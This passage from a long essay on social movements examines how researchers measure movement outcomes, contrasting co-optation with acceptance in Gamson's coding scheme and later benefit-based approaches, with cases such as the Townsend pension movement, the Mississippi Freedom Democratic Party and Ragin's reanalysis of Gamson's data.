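2. The county court starts sending them small claims, which gives the centre a steady supply of cases.
3. The court pays for a coordinator and asks for monthly figures on the number of cases settled. Long neighbourhood feuds, which rarely settle in a month, begin to look like a poor use of time.
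4. The court requires every mediator to hold a certificate. Volunteers who cannot spare the time for the course drop out, and retired lawyers replace them.

In the end, people with small claims get a faster and cheaper hearing than before, but the court decides which disputes the centre hears and who may mediate them. No step was obviously a surrender, since the volunteers needed cases and then money, and a certificate protects the public from bad mediators. Someone who looked only at the last step would miss that the centre still had enough independence to refuse the earlier ones.

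Gamson's coders would probably have recorded this centre as a full response, because the court recognised it and its constituency got a quicker and cheaper way to settle disputes, which was part of what the centre had wanted. The codes would not have recorded the loss of local control. Coy and Hedeen instead treat co-optation as varying by degree along several dimensions, so a centre can depend heavily on a court for its cases and still train its volunteers as it likes.

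Coy and Hedeen's model comes from one movement, so it cannot show how many groups that take the early steps go on to the later ones. The mediators were also unusual because they offered a service the courts could use. The airport residents want the authority to stop doing something, and it cannot absorb a demand for quiet nights the way a court absorbs a mediation scheme. But it could take over the residents' noise monitoring, hire the volunteer who runs it, and publish the results in a form that nobody reads. Coy and Hedeen suggest only that all or part of the model may help with other movements, which seems about right.

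### Co-optation or reform?

Community mediation shows that a movement can spread its methods while losing some of its aims. In such cases, it is hard to say whether the authority reformed or the movement gave in. In *Subject to Negotiation* (2008), the sociologist Alexa Trumpy tried to distinguish co-optation from other outcomes in a campaign against a corporation. Trumpy looked for the steps that lead from a company's first contact with its critics to either co-optation or corporate reform.

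Acceptance and co-optation often look identical at first. In either case, a company can invite its critics to talk, the critics suspend their boycott, and the two sides announce a joint project. In the late 1980s, local groups working with the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes campaigned against the foam boxes in which McDonald's sold its hamburgers. In 1990 the company formed a task force on waste with the Environmental Defense Fund, a national organisation that took no money for the work. Within months, McDonald's announced it would phase out the foam boxes in the United States.

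Someone who counts boxes will call this reform, since the company changed what it did. One of the local campaigners could reply that the company dealt with a more comfortable partner to avoid dealing with the people outside its restaurants. Both could be right. Under Gamson's scheme, the Environmental Defense Fund would be coded as a full response and the Clearinghouse as a preemption. Each code is reasonable for its group, but coding the groups separately hides the possibility that the company accepted one to avoid accepting the other.

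Co-optation and reform differ in how the two sides reached the result, so tracing the mechanisms is a better way to distinguish them than looking at the result itself. If a company changes its purchasing before its critics soften their demands, reform is a plausible description. If the critics soften first and the company then meets the softer demands, co-optation is at least as plausible as reform. However, a close study of one campaign cannot show how common either sequence is.

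### When an authority wants independent critics

Much of this discussion assumes that an authority would co-opt its critics if it could. Holdo (2019) questions this in *Cooptation and non-cooptation*, arguing that elites can engage with protesters without co-opting them. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson define co-opting as using apparently cooperative practices to absorb contenders without giving them any new advantages. The contenders can then no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose their legitimacy and political relevance.

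This result suits an authority that wants its critics to disappear. But an authority sometimes needs legitimacy that it cannot supply for itself, and a group that everyone sees as under its control cannot provide it. Holdo and Bengtsson argue that in such cases it is rational to cooperate in a way that keeps both sides independent. They think this happens often between movements and state institutions.

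Suppose the airport authority has made its planes quieter, but nobody believes its figures. People may believe them if the residents' group checks the measurements and agrees, but probably not if the authority has been paying the group's rent. The authority therefore has a selfish reason to let the group stay independent, and even to put up with its insults.

President Lyndon Johnson's relationship with Martin Luther King was somewhat like this. In early 1965 King talked with Johnson about voting rights while leading the campaign in Selma, Alabama. That campaign built public support for the bill Johnson sent to Congress in March, which an organisation run from the White House could hardly have done. King stayed independent enough to condemn Johnson's war in Vietnam two years later.

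The argument explains why a group can take a seat without losing its independence, but not why its constituency would gain anything. In the airport case, the authority wants the group to vouch for its noise figures. It can get that without changing any of the cargo flights that land at three in the morning. The group would then have acceptance and independence but no gains, which falls in Gamson's co-optation cell. Holdo and Bengtsson would not call it co-optation, because the authority has not absorbed the group. The authority's incentive also lasts only as long as it needs an outside voice. Once the public trusts the figures, the authority may respond to the group more slowly.

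### What the activists think they are doing

The accounts so far mostly describe what authorities do to challengers. In *The Problem with 'Cooptation'* (2014), the sociologist Pablo Lapegna objected that the word hides what activists are doing. In the sentence "the authority co-opted the chair", only the authority acts. The chair may have joined the noise committee to get access to flight records that she plans to use in a lawsuit, or because the group was down to eleven active members and could not have blocked the road again.

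Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, reports a related complaint among scholars of social movements. They argue that people who talk of co-optation bring in vague ideas about authenticity and judge activists morally in terms remote from the activists' own experience of politics. Some therefore prefer to keep morality out of the analysis. Guevara Fino disagrees and wants to study authenticity and moral judgment directly, which seems sensible, since activists often accuse each other of selling out and the accusation can split a group.

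Lapegna's objection is a good reason to interview the people involved and to avoid using "co-optation" as an insult, but the concept is still useful. Even if the chair has excellent reasons for joining the committee, it can still wear her down. Her account also needs checking, because someone who has accepted a salary or a title has an interest in describing that as strategy. If she says she joined to get the flight records, a researcher can find out whether she got them and whether anyone filed the lawsuit.

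### Where Gamson's cell goes wrong

A group can fall into Gamson's co-optation cell without going through the process of co-optation. In one invented version of the airport campaign, the group's chair takes her seat on the noise committee, but the group goes on blocking the terminal road and still demands seven quiet hours. The authority needs the cargo contract more than it minds the blockades, so it holds out and the flights continue. Gamson's coders would have classed the group as co-opted because it was accepted and won nothing, even though the seat changed neither its demand nor its tactics.

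The coders could hardly have noticed the difference, because their rules treated a challenge as over once the group was accepted, and the outcome codes do not record whether the group kept up its pressure afterwards. When a seat leads to co-optation, that process takes place largely in the years after acceptance, which the coding leaves out.

In another version, the chair hears at every meeting that seven hours is unrealistic. The group stops its blockades as a gesture of good faith and cuts its demand to one quiet hour, which the authority grants. The chair calls this a breakthrough, and the director calls it a partnership. A coder who compared the result with the original demand might still record a failure, but one who compared it with the group's final demand would record a full response. Recording a full response would be a mistake, but an easy one to make, because historians often write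 backwards from the final settlement.

In the last version, the authority never deals with the group. It offers the chair a well-paid job in community relations, she resigns from the group to take it, and the group folds within a year. Because she left the group, her post would not count as inclusion, and Gamson's coders would have recorded a collapse. Yet hiring away a group's leader is one of the clearest ways to absorb a challenge.

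These errors affect the figure of five co-opted groups out of twenty-five accepted ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that two of the five had fought on and lost, while four of the twenty full responses had exchanged a large demand for a small gain. Seven accepted groups would then have gone through the process. If none of the full responses involved such an exchange, the number would be three. The four outcomes don't rule out either case. Gamson's 20 per cent is an estimate of how often accepted groups won no gains, and the share that authorities tamed could be higher or lower.

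Gamson had good reasons to leave the process out. He wanted to compare groups across a century and a half, and a coder can establish whether wages rose more reliably than whether a union leader became discouraged. Selznick's definition requires an organisation to be averting a threat, and that intent is particularly hard to establish because few officials write down that they are offering a seat to keep someone quiet. An offer made in good faith can also have the same effect as a cynical one.

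Falling activity is easier to observe but nearly as hard to interpret. Piven and Cloward worried that access to elites draws organisers away from disruption, but members also drift away because they are tired or have got what they wanted. A drop in attendance after a group's chair joins a committee is weak evidence of co-optation if attendance had already been falling for two years.

### What a fuller definition must record

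A fuller definition has to cover what the authority offered, what the group gave up, how its demands changed and what its constituency received. The three airport groups look quite different when these details are listed beside Gamson's codes.

| | Kept fighting | Cut its demand | Lost its chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the authority offered** | A committee seat | A committee seat | A paid job for the chair |
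| **What the group gave up** | Nothing | Its blockades | Its leader |
| **What changed in its demands** | Nothing | Seven quiet hours became one | The demand lapsed with the group |
| **What the residents received** | Nothing | One quiet hour | Nothing |
| **Gamson's outcome** | Co-optation | Full response | Collapse |

Only the first group has Gamson's label, and it is the only one of the three that shows no sign of the process.

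A researcher can partly infer the motive behind an offer from its terms, such as who chooses the person who fills the seat, whether she may speak publicly about what she hears, and whether the authority wants anything in return. A group may give up a tactic, an ally or its freedom to criticise, even without being asked. To see whether its demands changed, a researcher needs a list of them from before the offer, since people tend to remember having asked for roughly what they got. A changed demand does not prove co-optation, because the group may have learned that its claim was mistaken or decided that a smaller one would help its constituency sooner.

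The Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party received an unusually clear offer in August 1964. Black Mississippians and their allies had founded the party because the state's regular Democrats shut them out, and it asked the Democratic national convention to seat its delegates in place of the all-white regular delegation. President Johnson's allies offered two seats, named the two men who would fill them, and promised that future conventions would refuse delegations from states that discriminated against Black voters. To accept, the party would have had to give up its claim to replace the regulars.

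The delegates voted the offer down and kept their demand unchanged. A coder using Gamson's table would struggle to decide whether the national party had accepted them, since it bargained with them but also tried to choose their representatives. Most Black Mississippians still could not vote when the convention ended. However, the promise about future conventions remained in force despite the refusal, and in 1968 the national party turned the regulars away and seated a racially mixed Mississippi delegation that included members of the group that had refused the two seats.

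## What have later researchers measured instead?

The national Democrats' promise to refuse delegations from states that discriminated against Black voters changed the rules for later conventions. It fits neither of Gamson's measures, because it did not make the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party an accepted spokesman or bring Black Mississippians anything that year. Researchers after Gamson kept finding similar results. Some added steps between acceptance and new advantages, or beyond both. Others stopped counting acceptance as a result and looked only at what the constituency received.

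### From a hearing to a quiet night

The political scientist Paul Schumaker published a longer, five-level scale in 1975, the same year as Gamson's book. Each level describes a way authorities can respond to a protest group's demands. Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander used the scale in a chapter of *The Politics of Social Protest* (1995), edited by Jenkins and Klandermans.

At the airport, access responsiveness means the authority is willing to hear the residents' concerns. Agenda responsiveness means it puts night landings before a board meeting that could vote on them. Policy responsiveness means the board bans landings between eleven and six. Output responsiveness means controllers actually send late planes elsewhere, and impact responsiveness is how much better people under the approach path sleep.

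A campaign can stall at any of these points. The board could pass a ban that exempts delayed flights, and the cargo airline could then report most of its flights as delayed. Or the authority could enforce the ban strictly, and the airline could send its freight by lorry past the same homes. With only Gamson's two codes, a researcher has to decide whether each case counts as a new advantage. On Schumaker's scale, the first case is policy without output, and the second is output without impact.

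Burstein and colleagues wanted the finer scale because Gamson had left out the political process between a challenge and a substantive change. They hoped it would separate movements that change society from those that win symbolic victories, such as a law that nobody enforces. They treat Schumaker's access as similar to Gamson's acceptance, but the two are only loosely alike. Their examples of access are testifying at a congressional hearing and submitting a brief to a court, and a committee can hear a witness without treating her as anyone's valid spokesman. Access is therefore easier to win than acceptance, so a study that measures access will tend to find more groups that won it but gained nothing else.

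They also assume that a group has to gain access before it can win a change in policy. Gamson's six preempted groups won advantages without acceptance, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption unless officials had given them some sort of hearing. But there is some evidence that access and policy gains have different causes. Burstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Mueller, who found that violent protest brought symbolic reassurance more readily than actual change. In Gamson's data, large groups won access more easily but had little advantage in winning policy gains.

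By 1995 most studies measured policy responsiveness, fewer measured access, and very few measured anything else. Burstein and colleagues blamed the way many scholars define a movement, which is by its exclusion from politics. Once a group has regular access, these scholars reclassify it as a lobby and lose interest, just when they could find out what the access achieved. The NAACP, the largest American civil rights organisation, dealt regularly with Congress well before the 1960s, yet nobody would say that it had left the civil rights movement by then. Burstein and colleagues instead define movements by their tactics, so a group that still organises sit-ins or boycotts some of the time remains a movement, however often its leaders testify.

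### Changing the rules

Herbert Kitschelt, another political scientist, compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He distinguished procedural gains, which open a way into decision-making, from substantive gains, which change policy. He credited Gamson with this distinction but thought Gamson had omitted a third kind of result, structural change in the political system. His main example of structural change is the rise of a new political party.

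Kitschelt's cases include some fairly hollow procedural gains. When the Socialists came to power in France, they allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional bodies could overrule the results. The government and the electricity company also threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship. In West Germany and the United States, opponents could challenge nuclear licences in court, but when he wrote, no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked one. The lawsuits may still have delayed some plants and made them more expensive, so the licences alone do not show whether suing was worthwhile.

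The state did not have to accept a particular organisation in either example, since any voter or litigant could use the procedure. Procedural gains are therefore a broader category than acceptance and, like acceptance, may not lead to anything further.

Burstein and colleagues added structural change to Schumaker's scale as a sixth level. Their main example is the abolition of literacy tests, which helped both the Black people whom the tests had kept from voting and less-educated white people. They admit that structural change differs from the other levels. It is not a step beyond impact, because the airport residents could win the right to elect half the authority's board and still be woken at three every night for years.

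Structural gains are also hard to classify under Gamson's distinction. A vote is a way into politics, much like acceptance. But unlike a committee seat, it belongs to everyone in the constituency, including people who have never heard of the group.

### What reached the constituency

In a chapter of *How Social Movements Matter* (1999), edited by Giugni, McAdam and Tilly, Edwin Amenta and Michael Young base a standard on the difference between what an organisation holds and what its constituency receives. They measure a challenger's impact by the collective benefits it produces, meaning gains for a whole group that cannot easily be withheld from people who took no part. A quiet night is a collective benefit because the authority cannot stop the planes only for dues-paying members.

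They argued against the more usual practice of judging a movement by its own programme. Burstein and colleagues gave sensible reasons for that practice. Researchers can find a group's public demands in newspapers and leaflets and follow how they change. Members usually agree on these demands, even when they disagree about much else, and the demands are what the authorities and the public respond to.

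Amenta and Young reply that authorities often respond with something the group never asked for. A researcher who checks results only against the group's programme will then record a failure, even if the constituency gained a great deal. A programme can also contain demands that would do the constituency little good. Gamson himself doubted that some proposals from the National Union for Social Justice, led by the priest Charles Coughlin in the 1930s, would have helped Coughlin's poor and unemployed followers. Winning those demands in full would still have counted as success.

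By this standard, a challenger can also make things worse for the people it represents. Suppose the airport authority had been about to move some night flights to the daytime, but dropped the plan after the road blockade to show that it would not yield to pressure. The residents would be worse off than if nobody had protested. Gamson's table has no cell for this outcome, since even a collapse only leaves them where they were.

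Amenta and Young sort the benefits that challengers win from the state into three levels:

- **One-off benefits.** The government makes a single decision with no lasting flow of benefits. In 1936, American veterans of the First World War won early payment of a bonus due in 1945, which did nothing for veterans of later wars. A more respectful official name for a group also belongs here.
- **Continuing benefits.** A law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a benefit, and officials keep delivering it until someone manages to change the law. Pensions are the standard example, and most challengers aim for something at this level.
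- **Structural benefits.** The constituency gains lasting influence over later decisions, for instance by winning the vote or the right to bargain collectively. Amenta and Young call this a kind of "metacollective benefit", because it makes future campaigns more productive.

They apply the same levels to private employers. Back pay after a stoppage is a one-off benefit, a higher wage rate in a contract is a continuing one, and a right to share in investment decisions is structural.

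Amenta and Young excluded acceptance of an organisation from this list because it does not in itself help anyone outside the organisation, and may lead its leaders to sell out the people they speak for. An employer inviting union leaders to lunch, for example, is not a collective benefit. But they make an exception for some forms of institutional access, such as bargaining rights that all the workers in an industry exercise through democratic decisions. In that case the workers hold the right, and the leaders use it on their behalf. This exception brings back part of what Gamson counted as acceptance, but only where the constituency has some control over it.

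### The Townsend Plan

Amenta and Young's main example is the Townsend movement, which Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began in 1934. It demanded pensions of $200 a month, funded by a special sales tax. Recipients would have had to stop working and spend the money within the month. The movement had about a million members at its peak in 1936 and also campaigned for smaller versions in individual states. Neither Congress nor any state ever adopted a Townsend Plan.

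The movement could be coded as any of Gamson's four outcomes. A researcher who counts only Townsend's plan itself as a new advantage will find none. Washington also showed little sign of accepting the movement, since a House committee investigated it in 1936 and the House cited Townsend for contempt after he walked out of a hearing. Without new advantages or acceptance, the outcome is collapse. If the researcher instead counts the much smaller pensions in the Social Security Act of 1935 as new advantages, the outcome is preemption.

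In California the movement was far more popular with politicians. The state legislature passed the "memorials" the movement wanted, formal resolutions asking Congress to enact the plan. These treated the movement's demand as legitimate but did not quite recognise Townsend as spokesman for the old, so a strict coder might not count them as acceptance. A more generous coder would record co-optation, or a full response if the Social Security pensions also counted.

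The memorials delighted Townsend's keenest supporters but did little for old people in California. Amenta and Young cite the historian Jackson Putnam's argument that such gestures may even have hurt the state's own pensions. That is plausible, because a legislator could please the movement by voting for a resolution that cost California nothing, and then leave the pensions alone.

A researcher using the collective-benefit standard would start with the old, who supplied most of the movement's members and would have received the money. The researcher would then look at every kind of pension they could have gained, and compare the amounts, the number of recipients and the rules for getting them. The Social Security Act created Old-Age Assistance, which helped states pay pensions to the needy, and Old-Age Insurance, the programme Americans now call Social Security. By 1939 every state had an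 assistance programme. Congress amended the Act in favour of the old that year and again in 1950, when the movement was already in decline. These benefits were large and continuing. Amenta and Young write that if the movement brought them about, it was one of the most influential challengers in American history.

They do not claim that it did. The Depression made old people poor and angry enough to join Townsend's clubs, but it also gave politicians reasons to provide pensions whether or not the clubs existed. The timing is another reason for caution, because the movement was barely a year old when the Act passed and peaked a year later. The movement is more likely to have affected the size of state pensions and the later amendments. Amenta and Young recommend comparing many places where a movement was strong with others where it was weak, and the differences among the states would make this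 possible.

The movement may also have done harm. In the 1934 election for governor of California, it opposed the novelist Upton Sinclair, who promised old people $50 a month but would not endorse the Townsend Plan. It helped his conservative opponent, Frank Merriam, who endorsed the plan knowing that this committed him to nothing in California. Merriam won. Old Californians might have received more under Sinclair, but Amenta and Young leave that question open, and Sinclair would still have needed the legislature's votes.

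### Agenda, content, passage and implementation

Amenta and Young divide lawmaking into stages to find out whether a movement caused a benefit. They credit the movement only if it put an issue on the political agenda, improved the content of a proposal, or won over legislators whose votes the proposal needed. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) adds implementation, since a law that officials carry out reliably is more likely to keep producing benefits.

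A proposal that fails at any stage gives the constituency nothing. Amenta and Young still count influence over a single stage as an impact, because it raises the expected value of the benefits. Suppose the airport board has a 20 per cent chance of taking up night flights this year and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of passing the draft rule, which offers two quiet hours a night. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.2 quiet hours a night.

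If the residents double the chance that the board takes up the issue, the expected gain doubles to 0.4 hours. Getting four quiet hours into the draft would have the same effect, as long as the board remained as likely to pass it. But if the tougher draft cut the chance of passage to 20 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.16 hours, less than the 0.2 hours the residents started with. If the authority then enforced the rule on only half of all nights, each of these figures would halve.

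Ignoring acceptance is a problem if acceptance helps a group get its demands onto the agenda. A committee seat that doubled the chance of a board vote would be worth as much as a blockade that did the same. Amenta and Young would count the effect on the agenda but not the seat itself. This is consistent as long as somebody checks whether the seat had such an effect, and Amenta and Young say that the effect of access on benefits needs its own theory and evidence.

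Movements seem to be more effective at setting the agenda than at getting policies adopted or implemented, although a place on the agenda guarantees them less. Bosi, Giugni and Uba (2016) report this in *The Consequences of Social Movements*, and Amenta and colleagues describe the research in much the same way. A group that gets its issue debated but goes no further has won something closer to acceptance than to new advantages, even though newspapers may report it as progress on policy.

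Researchers disagree about how often movements influence policy. Amenta and colleagues found that most case studies credit the movement with some influence, but these studies mainly cover the largest movements. A broader review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), synthesised articles in sixty-eight journals, selecting those that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy groups. Most often, neither had influenced policy.

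Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about one movement because they measured different things. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of the civil rights movement's effect on equal employment laws. Burstein counted how many members of Congress sponsored the bills and found no influence from protest. Wayne Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Both could be right, since protest might make a bill more comprehensive without winning it more sponsors. Kolb concludes that such different measures make the findings very hard to compare.

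### Why acceptance dropped out and inclusion stayed

By 2010 most scholars of the political effects of movements had set acceptance aside. According to Amenta and colleagues, they did so because democratic states generally recognise the organisations that challenge them. If nearly every group can get a meeting with an official, researchers can't learn much about which groups have influence by coding for acceptance.

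This reason applies best to the democratic states they were writing about. Companies have no general duty to hear their critics, and many refuse to. Acceptance can still be hard to win for a group that targets companies, and a researcher who stopped recording it would miss a real difference between groups.

Amenta and colleagues keep a modified version of inclusion, one of Gamson's four signs of acceptance. They focus on challengers who gain positions in the state through election or appointment, because people in those positions can go on to produce collective benefits. A campaigner who becomes a legislator can vote on laws, and one who joins a government department may be able to draft rules or decide how strictly to enforce them.

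Some evidence suggests that working inside institutions can change policy. Bosi and colleagues cite Lee Ann Banaszak's research on feminists who worked inside the American government between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations and won concrete policy changes. In northern Europe, environmentalists entered political institutions through green parties. In the United States, where lasting movement parties have not taken hold, challengers have tried to influence the two main parties' platforms, but these do not bind candidates for Congress.

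American challengers are much more likely to gain positions by appointment than by election. Amenta and colleagues warn researchers to distinguish between appointing people who took part in a challenge and appointing members of its constituency. If the airport authority gives a board seat to a retired pilot who lives under the approach path but never joined the campaign, it can say that it has included the residents even though it has not included the challenger. The pilot may also consider the noise reasonable.

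Their version of inclusion still covers very different posts, including appointments to regular government departments and to commissions on a specific issue. A department head may be able to change a rule, whereas a commission member may only be able to recommend changing it. Researchers therefore need to know what a position allows its holder to decide, as well as who holds it.

### Victories that provoke reversals

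Even a gain that reaches the constituency may not last. Some sociologists now distinguish a victory over the immediate target from lasting success, which they think depends on how everyone else with a stake responds. Two protests on American campuses illustrate the difference.

In the autumn of 2015, Black students at the University of Missouri protested against racist abuse and the administration's slow response to it. A graduate student went on hunger strike, and the football team refused to play until the university's president left. The president and the campus chancellor resigned in November. The governing board then promised diversity training and more support for people who experienced discrimination.

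Over the next two years, the number of new students fell by a third, and the number of new Black students by 41 per cent. State legislators, who saw the resignations as a surrender, cut the university's funding. The university temporarily closed seven dormitories and eliminated more than 400 jobs.

Yale students' demands included a new name for Calhoun College, which honoured a leading defender of slavery. Yale's president refused in April 2016, but after more protests he appointed a committee to write general principles for renaming buildings. Another committee applied them to Calhoun, and the university renamed the college in 2017. Faculty and alumni who disliked giving in to protesters could accept a decision based on rules that applied to every building. In the two years after the protests, the number of Black first-year students rose by 27 per cent.

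The comparison supports the point that a win can antagonise people outside the dispute, but it is weaker evidence about tactics because the two universities were in different positions. Yale turns away most of its applicants and could fill its places after almost any scandal, while Missouri depended on applications and on the legislature. Some of the Black students who avoided Missouri probably went to other universities and may have lost little, while those already enrolled may have benefited from the new measures. Whether the protest left its constituency better off depends partly on which of these students one counts.

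A researcher can account for reversals by recording how long a gain lasts as well as whether it arrives. Gamson's fifteen-year window was long enough to include late gains, but a yes-or-no code does not distinguish a benefit that lasted from one that a legislature later took back.

### What the replacements cost

The schemes line up only roughly with Gamson's two measures.

| Scheme | Closest to acceptance | Closest to new advantages | Outside both |
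|---|---|---|---|
| Schumaker | Access | Policy, output, impact | Agenda |
| Burstein and colleagues | Access | Policy, output, impact | Agenda, structural change |
| Kitschelt | Procedural gains | Substantive gains | Structural change |
| Amenta and Young, benefits | None | One-off and continuing benefits | Structural benefits, harm to the constituency |
| Amenta and Young, policy stages | None | Passage | Agenda, content |
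| Amenta and colleagues | Inclusion in state positions | Policy benefits, implementation | New democratic rights, new parties |

Some of these placements are debatable. Jenkins and Klandermans, in the introduction to their collection, group agenda setting with acceptance, whereas Burstein and colleagues treat it as part of the process that Gamson left out. An issue can reach the agenda without any official accepting the group that raised it, so it seems better to treat the two separately.

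The collective-benefit standard departs furthest from Gamson and is the hardest to apply. Amenta and Young concede that a researcher may struggle even to identify the constituency. Townsend claimed that his plan would help everyone by ending unemployment, so treating the old as its beneficiaries involves a judgment. An animal rights group's constituency could be the animals or the people who care about them. A law that moved experiments out of public view might comfort some of those people without helping the animals.

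They also concede that it is hard to choose which benefits to look for, and to compare the value of pensions, which come in dollars, with that of a better public image for old people. The underlying question is what is really in a group's interest. Amenta and Young would start from the group's own demands, then use hindsight and knowledge of other cases, which activists lack, to consider alternatives that could also have helped.

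That gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Amenta and Young suggest that the Townsend Plan's requirement to stop working could count as a disadvantage for old people. A sixty-two-year-old who enjoyed her job would probably agree, but a worn-out miner of the same age might have thought it the best part of the plan. Researchers can check whether Congress enacted the $200 pension without settling that disagreement, and different researchers can get the same answer from the record of legislation.

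Looking beyond the programme also makes it easier for researchers to find what they hope to find. Over fifteen years, almost any large constituency will receive something that a sympathetic researcher could call a benefit, and a hostile one could probably find a loss. Listing the possible benefits and harms before looking at the results would help, as would reporting separately whether the group won what it had publicly demanded. Townsend did not win what he had demanded, but old people's pensions grew, and he may or may not have contributed to that growth.

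## Does acceptance help a group win gains later?

The federal government never really accepted Townsend's movement, so the movement's history cannot show whether acceptance would have brought old people larger pensions. Among Gamson's fifty-three groups, those that won acceptance were nearly four times as likely as the rest to win new advantages. Acceptance may have helped them win, but an antagonist may also accept a group because it has already decided to give way, or a group's strength may explain both its acceptance and its gains.

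### Two views of what access does

The case for access is mostly practical. The chair of the airport residents' group might learn from a committee paper in March that the authority plans to renew the cargo contract in June, which gives her three months to organise against it. She might meet an engineer who privately thinks the night flights could move, or get a sentence changed in a draft rule before anyone votes on it. Judd (2022), in *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking*, notes that scholars widely regard shaping a bill while a committee is writing it as the most effective form of lobbying, and that groups typically need strong connections with individual politicians to do it. Fishman and Everson argue that protest movements can also succeed through conversation with people in power, and they object to the common assumption that movements win major concessions mainly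 through disruption.

Piven and Cloward (1977), in *Poor People's Movements*, take nearly the opposite view. They studied four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare recipients of the 1960s. In their account, whatever gains these movements made came from mass defiance, and access to people in power tended to weaken that defiance.

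They argue that at the height of a wave of protest, officials who fear disorder look for organisations to deal with, ask for their views and invite them to air their grievances before official bodies. This makes the organisations look influential, but the officials are responding to the unrest. Organisers also need money and recognition to keep their organisations going. People in power are willing to supply both because organisers who are signing up members and drafting constitutions are not spreading the strike. Most of the organisations fade away when the unrest ends, and the few that survive do so by becoming more useful to their sponsors than to the poor.

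On this view, protesters who accept access give up whatever else they could have won while officials were still frightened. That loss is hard to estimate, partly because Piven and Cloward also say that insurgency is always short-lived. If a wave of protest will end within a year whatever its leaders do, a group that turns down a seat will soon lose its power to threaten officials anyway, so a group that accepts one near the end of the wave may give up very little.

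Piven and Cloward also treat the industrial unions as a partial exception. The unions became permanent and kept protecting their members' interests, which Piven and Cloward attribute to the workers' position in mass-production industries. Unlike welfare recipients, car workers can stop production again in a later dispute. This suggests that access does the least harm to groups that can return to disruption whenever they need to.

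Massad disputes their history too, arguing in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that disruption did not produce Section 7(a), the clause in a 1933 law that promised American workers the right to organise, because there were very few strikes at the time. Massad accepts that later strikes forced the federal government to step in and clarify its policy. So disruption probably mattered more for getting the promise clarified than for winning it.

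### What Gamson's winners had in common

If Piven and Cloward are right, acceptance should do least for organisations of poor people. A later analysis of Gamson's codes, in Ragin's *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023), seems to point the other way. Ragin looked only at the twenty-six groups that won new advantages to find which traits they shared, so the analysis cannot show whether groups that won none had the same traits.

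Ragin used the same five yes-or-no conditions as in his teaching notes: bureaucratic organisation, a low-status constituency, a displacement goal, outside help and acceptance. He then told the software that bureaucracy, outside help and acceptance could contribute to success only when present, and a displacement goal only when absent. He left low status open because he expected its role to depend on the other conditions.

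The software sorted the winners by their combination of conditions. Ragin dropped five combinations that each described a single group, which left twenty-one groups in seven combinations. The software then removed conditions that seemed to make no difference. For example, two groups won without bureaucracy, outside help or acceptance. Neither had a low-status constituency or wanted to displace anyone, so the software treated those three conditions as unnecessary for any group with the same kind of constituency and goal.

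After some simplification, Ragin arrived at this result:

~low status · ~displacement + low status · ~displacement · acceptance · (outside help + bureaucracy) → new advantages

To win new advantages, groups whose constituencies did not have low status needed only a goal short of displacement. Groups with low-status constituencies also needed acceptance and either a bureaucratic organisation or outside help. The first combination covers eleven of the twenty-six winners and the second covers thirteen. Ragin concludes that groups representing low-status people had a much narrower path to new advantages.

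The same contrast appears in the underlying counts, where thirteen of the fourteen low-status winners had acceptance, compared with seven of the other twelve winners. A poorly regarded constituency may have needed an accepted organisation to turn its grievances into a lasting agreement, while a better-regarded one could get results without one.

Whether "needed" is the right word depends heavily on the five groups Ragin dropped. His reason was sensible, since a combination with only one group may be a fluke or a coding error. But he also points out that researchers can try different cut-offs, and applying the same rules to his published data then gives quite different recipes.

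| Smallest combination kept | Winners kept | Low-status constituencies | Other constituencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 26 | No displacement goal, plus either bureaucracy or both acceptance and outside help | Either no displacement goal or acceptance |
| Two groups (Ragin's choice) | 21 | No displacement goal, plus acceptance and either bureaucracy or outside help | No displacement goal |
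| Three groups | 11 | No displacement goal, plus acceptance and bureaucracy | No recipe |

With the lowest cut-off, bureaucratic groups with low-status constituencies no longer need acceptance. This result depends on a single group, which had a bureaucratic organisation and won without acceptance or outside help. The recipe for other constituencies is also fragile, because it relies on the two groups that won with none of the three helpful conditions. If one of them had been miscoded, Ragin's cut-off would have removed that combination, and the recipe would have required either acceptance or outside help.

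### What the winners cannot show

Ragin's analysis leaves out the failures, so its recipes describe what winners had, which may not have been enough to win. Gamson's full set of codes allows a partial check. Fourteen of the fifty-three groups fit the recipe for low-status constituencies, and thirteen of those won new advantages, so that recipe holds up well. The other recipe does worse, since three of Gamson's five co-opted groups fit it but won no new advantages.

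Eleven of the thirteen low-status winners with acceptance were bureaucratic, so they probably included many unions. Piven and Cloward had already set the industrial unions apart, so these cases are weaker evidence against their argument than they first appear.

Ragin's coding also ruled out in advance any finding that acceptance did harm. Six winners lacked acceptance, and exclusion may have helped some of them by keeping their members angry and their leaders out of meetings. But Ragin had specified that acceptance could contribute only when present, so the software treated its absence in these cases as irrelevant.

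The codes also don't record the order of events. If an employer raised wages in May to end a strike and recognised the union in September, the codes would show acceptance and new advantages, just as they would if the union had won recognition first and then bargained for the raise.

Ragin describes the method as mainly descriptive and as an aid to causal interpretation, and he does not claim to have solved these problems. He recommends following the method with close study of individual cases. Here, that would mean checking the histories of the thirteen low-status groups to find out whether acceptance or gains came first.

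### Seats and shelter for homeless people

Homeless people cannot halt production by striking, so their organisations are a better guide than unions to what a seat at the table does for a weak group. For *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization* (2000), Daniel Cress and David Snow studied fifteen such organisations in eight American cities. They did fieldwork, then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that went with success.

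Thiem's *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations* coded four outcomes. Representation meant places for members on bodies such as city boards and task forces. Resources were things the organisation itself received, such as money or office space. Rights were legal or practical protections for homeless people, and relief was help such as shelter and housing. If a city gives a homeless organisation an office, that counts as resources but not relief, because it doesn't give anyone a place to sleep.

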